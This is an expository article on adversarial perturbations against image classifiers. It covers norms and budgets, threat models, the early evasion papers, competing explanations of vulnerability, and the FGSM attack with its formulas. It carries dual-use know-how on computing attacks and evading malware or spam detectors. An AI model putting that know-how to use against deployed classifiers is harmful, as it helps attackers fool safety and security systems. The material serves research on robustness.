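# Adversarial perturbations: how they are made, how models are trained against them, and how they make model outputs misleading

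## What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a machine-learning model's output wrong or misleading. The change is usually added to the model's input, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, shifting a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see can make an image classifier give the photograph a different label. Random noise of the same size has little effect on a good classifier, but an attacker who calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel value usually succeeds, at least against a model that hasn't been trained to resist such attacks.

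### From pixels to a loss

A classifier is a function. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers: for a colour photograph, three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which software usually rescales from the stored range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, $Z(x)$ stands for the logits and the whole classifier is

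$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and its logits for one picture of a cat are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the answer is "cat". If a perturbation changes the logits to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, and the answer is "dog". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them.

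To train such a model, or to attack it, one needs a single number for how wrong it is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\log F(x)_y.$$

In the example, the perturbation raises the loss from about 0.42 to about 1.04. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

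Training computes how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes how the loss would change if each input value changed slightly. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, a list with one entry per input value. If the entry for some pixel value is 3, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that getting this list takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training, also gives the gradient for the input. The two attacks that come up most often, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the many-step projected gradient descent (PGD), both use the input gradient.

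### How small is small

"Small" needs a definition, or a defence against small changes would claim nothing that anyone could check. Researchers write the perturbation as $\delta$, so that the adversarial example is $x + \delta$, and they require the size of $\delta$ to stay within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. They measure the size with a norm. Two norms matter most:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

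The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of $\varepsilon$ under this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel in the image, provided that no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and a budget under it lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. Changing one value from fully off to fully on gives a size of 1 under both, but changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12.

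The fractions have a denominator of 255 because most digital images store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so 1/255 is the smallest step the file can record. A budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, so a value stored as 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, the range is 104 to 136, a shift of at most about 6% of the full scale. The 8/255 budget is common for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and for ImageNet, a much larger set in 1,000 classes. The 16/255 budget appears in the disputes over logit pairing, a training method that penalises differences between the logits of two inputs.

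Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. For larger perturbations, the same $\varepsilon$ can be harmless on one dataset and destructive on another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that L-infinity noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture plain grey, so that no classifier could do better than guess. People can often still read the handwritten digits in MNIST after noise of 0.3, where the images are nearly pure black and white.

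A norm bound is a convenient but rough substitute for "a person would not notice". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel. Hardly anybody would notice, but for most images the change is large under any of these norms. A bound can also allow changes that people would notice, since among images at the same L2 distance from an original, some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged.

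Gilmer and colleagues also object that real attackers seldom need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have this need and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past the copyright filter, and their viewers put up with it. A malware author needs the program to keep working but has no reason to care how much its code differs from an earlier version. Knocking over a stop sign is also easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, an attack that is often cited.

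Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough for researchers to compare results, and because they think a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. That seems right for an attacker who can edit the image file, since someone free to make large changes can also make small ones. It is less clear for an attacker who works through a camera and cannot set each pixel. The converse does not hold for either attacker, because a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still fail on a cropped or rotated picture.

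Studying worst cases is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search might find one quickly.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model.

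As to what the attacker wants, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, $t$, that the attacker chose beforehand. In terms of the loss, the untargeted attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y),$$

which pushes the input away from the correct class, while the targeted attacker looks for

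$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, t),$$

which pulls it towards the chosen one.

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, so an attack method that can reach any chosen class is stronger than one that can only cause some error. A defence that holds only against targeted attacks, however, makes a weaker claim than one that holds against untargeted attacks, as Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) stress in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but many untargeted successes would miss a randomly chosen target. For example, if the tester picks a random target from ImageNet's 1,000 classes for a photograph of a terrier, the attack may have to make the model label it a teapot. An untargeted attack can succeed with any of the 999 wrong classes, some of which are other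 breeds of dog. A model might therefore resist the push towards "teapot" within the perturbation budget and still mistake one breed of terrier for another after a much smaller perturbation.

How well a targeted attack works depends heavily on how the tester picks the target class. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Trying every wrong class and keeping the easiest amounts to a slow untargeted attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, this sometimes works better than a direct untargeted attack, because many untargeted attacks only lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, and the two kinds of search can proceed differently.

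Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its architecture and all its parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters. There are many levels of access between these two. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness the model uses when it runs, and query access. A service that returns full probabilities also reveals more than one that returns only a label.

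Evaluators of defences generally assume the white-box case, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A model that resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one who knows less, but the reverse does not always hold. Keeping the parameters secret protects a model less than it might seem to, because a perturbation computed on one model often works on another (transferability).

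### The two papers of 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the current interest in neural networks. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters, which add up weighted evidence from the words of an email. They showed that a spammer could get past such a filter with a limited number of well-chosen changes, according to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). It was still unclear whether more complicated, non-linear classifiers would be as easy to fool.

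Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to answer that question in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted as a preprint in 2017. They considered classifiers that compute a score and flag an input as malicious when the score is positive. Their attack starts from a malicious input, takes small steps that lower the score, and moves back to the boundary of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. As an illustration, they caused a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to misclassify a handwritten "3" as a "7".

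Biggio and colleagues ran their main test on detectors of malware in PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing a keyword could break the file, so the attack could only add keywords. The linear detector missed the malware almost every time after 5 to 10 additions. They also tested an attacker who did not have the detector and instead trained a substitute, called a surrogate model, on just 100 files that the detector had labelled. This attacker did only slightly worse.

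Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards the features of legitimate files, the attack became much more likely to evade the networks. The plain gradient attack had failed to find evading files that existed all along.

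In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand deep image classifiers, and they expected that a tiny change to a picture would not change the classifier's answer. To test this, they looked for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label while every pixel stayed within its legal range. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They used a standard optimisation method, box-constrained L-BFGS, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest change that still produced that label.

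Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, found one for every network they studied and every image they tried. Each was hard to tell from the original. In their best-known demonstration, the ImageNet network AlexNet classified all the altered photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

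Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation and searched for the most damaging one within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation that caused a given error. Both formulations are still used, but most later work on defences fixes a limit because this gives a simple score, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

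### Who is misled

In all these experiments, the attack succeeds as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, as when a spam filter lets a message through, and nobody else need be involved. Often, though, a person acts on what the model reports. For example, someone shows a picture to an AI system, asks what is in it and believes the reply. Because the picture looks normal, the person has no reason to suspect the answer.

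An attacker may instead try to mislead an analyst who wants to know why a model gave its answer. Many tools explain a model's decision, for instance with a map of the pixels that influenced it most. An attacker can look for a perturbation that changes the map but not the answer, so that a correct decision seems to rest on the wrong evidence, or a biased decision on legitimate evidence.

A model's owner can also use a perturbation against outsiders. Outsiders sometimes query a model to build a copy of it, or to find out whether a certain person's data was in its training set. The owner can compute a perturbation and add it to the probabilities that the model returns. Ordinary users still get the right label, but an outsider who collects the exact probabilities learns something false from them.

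## Why small perturbations change a model's answer

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they lie in pockets scattered so finely through the input space that there is one near almost every image, although a random sample would hardly ever hit one. This didn't explain why a trained network would have such pockets. Later explanations attribute them to the way small changes add up in long sums, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data, or the way a network fits what it has learned into limited space.

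### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta.$$

Suppose that no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker raises the score most by adding $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracting $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative, so $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term then pushes the same way, and the total shift is

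$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, a single 8-bit step. Each value then changes the score by only about 0.00004, but if all the changes push the score in the same direction, together they shift it by about 5.9. If the score is the difference between the logits of two classes, a shift of that size can take the probability of the correct class from 95% to about 5%. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{n}$,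 or about 0.015. The deliberate perturbation shifts the score 388 times as far as typical noise of the same size, which is why a classifier can withstand noise but still be fooled by an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to small perturbations. Engineers build them from parts such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If the argument is right, a perturbation computed as though the network were linear should still cause errors, and FGSM computes such a perturbation. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong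 answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues also followed a single digit along the attack direction while increasing the step size. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the path. If wrong answers lay in finely scattered pockets, the errors would have been isolated. They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near one learned point. It got 55.4% of the perturbed digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the researchers tried to train deeper ones that resisted perturbations, the networks had high training error.

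The derivation leaves out the classifier's starting score. A shift of 5.9 matters only relative to that score, which may also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a classifier tells white images from black ones by adding up all 150,528 values with a weight of 0.01 each and comparing the total with that of a mid-grey image. A white image clears the threshold by about 753, so a shift of 5.9 doesn't change the classifier's answer. Tanay and Griffin made this kind of objection in 2016. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) reports that Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples and showed that the effect need not get worse as the number of dimensions rises. High dimension is therefore not enough by itself. The classifier's weights must also mostly cancel on ordinary images, so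 that the starting score is small compared with $\sum_i |w_i|$, and the linear account doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) challenged the linear account more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. They found a way to compute every region that a straight line crosses, then drew lines from each test image to its FGSM adversarial example and to a randomly perturbed copy at the same distance. If the linear account were literally true, the image and its adversarial example would lie in the same region. The lines in fact crossed many regions, and in normally trained networks the adversarial line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many per unit of distance as the random one.

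A network could still behave almost linearly along a path that crosses many regions if its slope hardly changed from one region to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path, and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that the path crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary ones, the opposite of what one would expect if excessive linearity made networks vulnerable.

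These results refute the claim that the network is linear between an image and its adversarial example, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that small changes add up. If an outdated gradient gave the attacker in the example above the right direction for only 60% of the values, the other 40% would cancel two thirds of the gain from those values. The remaining shift of about 1.2 would still be nearly 80 times the standard deviation for random signs. An attack therefore only needs a gradient that gives the right direction somewhat more often than chance, which is possible even when the network is far from linear.

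### What the geometry of high dimensions can prove

Some researchers have tried to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier, linear or not. Their arguments rely on concentration of measure, which means that in high-dimensional probability distributions, almost all points tend to lie close to any region that isn't extremely improbable.

The cleanest case is one where each of the $n$ input values is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a region containing a share $p$ of all inputs. A standard theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, guarantees that the share of inputs within L2 distance $t$ of that region is at least

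$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + t\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For a classifier with an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. With 150,528 values, a typical input has a length of about $\sqrt{n} = 388$. A change of 0.6% of that length is therefore enough to spoil half of the inputs, whichever classifier one uses.

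The proof assumes that the classifier makes some errors, since a perfect one would have no error region for inputs to be near. It also assumes that the data spread out evenly in a great many directions. Photographs don't, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike and most combinations of pixel values look like television static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the variation among the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class and found only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions, although each photograph has 3,072 values. In 20 dimensions, a typical normal draw has a length of about 4.5. The theorem still holds there, but a change of 2.33 is more than half that length, so it is no longer a small perturbation.

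Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, accept that such barriers might exist for real datasets but point out that people can train reasonably robust classifiers on those datasets. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5, an ordinary network had an adversarial accuracy of 0.0% and an adversarially trained one had 70.90%. A limit on every classifier would apply to both networks, so it can't explain the difference between them.

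Other proofs make assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that fully connected ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at an L2 distance of roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from an input $x$ with $d$ values, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to the smallest distance possible. For our 150,528 values it is about 1/388 of the input's length, a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ like the one in the linear example. The first proof required each layer to be narrower than the one before. Later ones dropped that condition, and a 2025 proof covered convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, though its distance was not optimal. These theorems show that vulnerability can exist before a network has learned anything. They don't establish whether training removes it or adds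 to it, because trained weights are not random.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation, which concerns the mismatch between what a model and a person would count as a cat. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes the threshold. The results can still look like noise to a person. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in with the participation ratio,

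$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. This ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and equals the number of input values if the variation is the same in every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For an ImageNet network, it exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the "cat" region fills so much of the input space that every picture of a dog lies close to it. In a toy model where the region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072.

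The toy model supports the direction of the effect better than its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas a perturbation within the common budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 norm of at most about 1.7. The measured ratio may also restate the vulnerability as much as explain it. If tiny changes can turn noise into a confident "cat", the samples will remain nearly as varied as the noise they came from, which alone would make the ratio high. A result with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, adds to this suspicion, because the region for a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

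Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks with different degrees of robustness. Networks with lower-dimensional regions had higher adversarial accuracy, and images lay farther from their regions. Even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than human categories seem to have. Samples began to look right to people only for the few classes whose regions came closest to the number of dimensions estimated for human categories. The link between dimension and robustness is a correlation, so lowering the dimension might make a network robust, or robust training might lower the dimension as a side effect.

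### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas and colleagues look to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done their worst:

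$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. An example could be a faint texture that occurs more often in pictures of cats, but that an attacker can add or erase with invisible changes. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, so it does not push the network to rely on ears and tails rather than the faint texture. On this view, an adversarial perturbation changes real evidence about the class, and the network responds to that evidence as it was trained to.

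To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. They then added a targeted perturbation to each training image, with an L2 budget of 0.5, that made the classifier give it a different label, and saved the perturbed image with that label. In one version of the experiment, the new label was always the next class in the list, so every picture of a dog was perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

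Learning from the visible content would make the new network call dogs frogs and get nearly every test image wrong, whereas learning from the perturbations would make it right whenever the same patterns occur in real frogs. The new network classified 43.7% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the experimenters picked the new labels at random, accuracy rose to 63.3%. An ordinary network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and larger perturbations allowed, accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed labels and 87.9% with the random ones.

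Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they built a replacement that produced nearly the same activity in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They started each replacement from an unrelated photograph, so that any pattern the network ignored would have no connection with the label. Ordinary training on the new images gave 85.40% accuracy on clean images and 48.20% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%. When they built the replacements using an ordinary network instead, accuracy under attack was 0.82%. The training method was the same each time, so the data must account for much of the difference.

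In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh asked whether the perturbations might contain weak traces of visible features that the new network could pick up. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten features that he could prove to be robust. With random labels it reached 23.5% on clean images, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. With fixed labels it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% result with fixed labels is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% result with random labels.

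Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, and that the second network partly copies the first. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restates their own claim. Their results held when the second network had a different architecture, so it could not have copied the first network's weights and must have copied features that work on real images.

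That answer is more convincing because not every set of images labelled by a model's mistakes can teach a second model. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a set that could not. To exclude any pattern that networks in general would recognise, he computed perturbations that pushed one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, on the correct class. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the network they were made for 98.6% of the time but produced the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations.

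Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed labels. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for networks trained on his special ones. The second group gave the shifted label for 75.9% of the images, as one would expect if they had learned only to label dogs as frogs. His perturbations seem to exploit quirks of one network that have no counterpart in real pictures.

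He also built a dataset with no faint patterns. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the noise. Barati and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea, in which a classifier's average error shrinks faster than its worst error as training data accumulate, so small wrong regions remain between the training points. They demonstrate it with polynomials and concede that it doesn't explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

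Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results, but said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, and that fixing a network's quirks would still leave the examples that do come from such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that don't rely directly on non-robust features. Its runs of the relabelling experiment again produced networks that did better than chance on clean images, whether the labels were random or fixed.

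### Features that share directions

Non-robust features explain what a perturbation changes in the picture, while a newer account concerns what happens inside the network. Many researchers think that a layer represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and that it represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, the directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from a layer of only 512 numbers.

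Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the layer's activity as $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from all the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05, the reading for $j$ goes up by 0.5 although $j$ itself has not changed. Small changes add up as in the linear account, but across features instead of pixels. This interference would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they combine many features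 that share directions with the target class but are otherwise unrelated to it.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The correct class can be recomputed after a perturbation to confirm that the network's new answer is wrong. They proved that the best perturbation for changing the answer from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the inputs of every class $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$, where $w_i$ is the direction for class $i$. They then ran PGD, which does not use this formula, and compared its perturbations with the predicted ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions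 and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with 0.00 for random perturbations.

This agreement is not very surprising, because the network in the test is linear, and a gradient attack on any linear network will move close to the best direction whether or not features overlap. The stronger evidence is that the perturbations alter the inputs of unrelated classes. If the class directions were perpendicular, $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$ would be zero for every class other than $j$ and $k$. The network could then also compute the true totals, and only a change that altered the correct answer could alter its output. So superposition is enough to create adversarial examples in this setting, though Stevinson and colleagues call it "sufficient (though not necessary)".

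They then trained vision transformers, a modern type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, with a narrow layer inserted before the final scores. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this layer had 20 to 100 dimensions. Successful attacks on these networks showed the structure that the theory predicts. A separate paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), tested the link in three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18, and concluded that superposition is "at least one causal factor". Neither paper shows how much of an ordinary image classifier's vulnerability comes from interference.

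### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts are compatible because they concern different stages of the same failure. Training may lead a network to rely on faint patterns, the network may have to store those patterns in overlapping directions, and a perturbation may then work by adding up thousands of small effects on them. Nakkiran's results are also compatible with this, since one network can have both useful faint patterns and quirks of its own. The relabelling experiment tests whether a given attack's perturbations contain useful features. They do if a new network can learn real classes from them, and probably don't if it can't. By that test, ordinary PGD perturbations contain at least some useful features.

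It is harder to tell whether non-robust features or interference is the cause. If the cause is non-robust features in the data, removing these faint patterns should make a network more robust without any change to its design, as happened when Ilyas and colleagues filtered their images. But filtered images may also give the network fewer features to store, which would reduce the overlap between them, so the interference account predicts the same result. The two accounts predict different results when the data stay the same and the network has more room to store features. If interference is the cause, a network with less overlap between its features will be harder to attack. If the faint patterns matter in themselves, a network with more room would still use them and an attacker could still change them.

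The strongest geometric claim, that no classifier could be robust, conflicts with the others. Human vision counts against it, since people recognise the same photographs and generally aren't fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. Salvatore and colleagues allow for robust classifiers, but claim that a network will not become as robust as a person until its classes vary in about as few directions as human ones do. A network that matched human robustness while its "cat" region still spread across thousands of dimensions would prove them wrong.

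## Computing a perturbation from the gradient

An attacker who has a network's parameters can use the input gradient to search for a perturbation. The gradient shows how to raise the loss by changing the image very slightly. It is less reliable for larger changes, because the gradient itself changes as the image does. The fastest attack computes the gradient once, while stronger attacks recompute it many times as they change the image.

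### One step: FGSM

Near an image $x$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

The perturbation enters here as it did in a linear classifier's score, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best choice within an L-infinity budget is again to follow the signs:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues write the perturbation in the fast gradient sign method as $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. To compute it, the attacker needs the model, the image and its correct label, and runs one forward and one backward pass through the network. To aim at a target class $t$ instead, the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t))$ from the image.

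The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 3. This suits the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change, so once one value has moved by $\varepsilon$, the others can move as far without increasing the norm. Under the L2 norm, the best single step is proportional to the gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) credits this variant to Miyato and colleagues. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), the manual for a software library of attacks, omits the sign function from its formula for FGSM. Implementing the formula as printed would give steps of the wrong size, and $\varepsilon$ would no longer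 be the largest change to any pixel.

In the 2014 test on MNIST, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 gave an error rate of 89.4% and an average confidence of 97.6% for a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "gibbon" after FGSM had changed each pixel value by about one 8-bit step.

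FGSM makes poor use of a larger budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against the classifier Inception v3. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale cut accuracy by half. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until $\varepsilon$ reached 32, and fell to almost zero only at 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. A budget of 32 allows every perturbation that a budget of 2 allows and vastly more, so an ideal attack would have gained a lot from the increase. FGSM gained little because it moved further in a direction that was right only near the original image.

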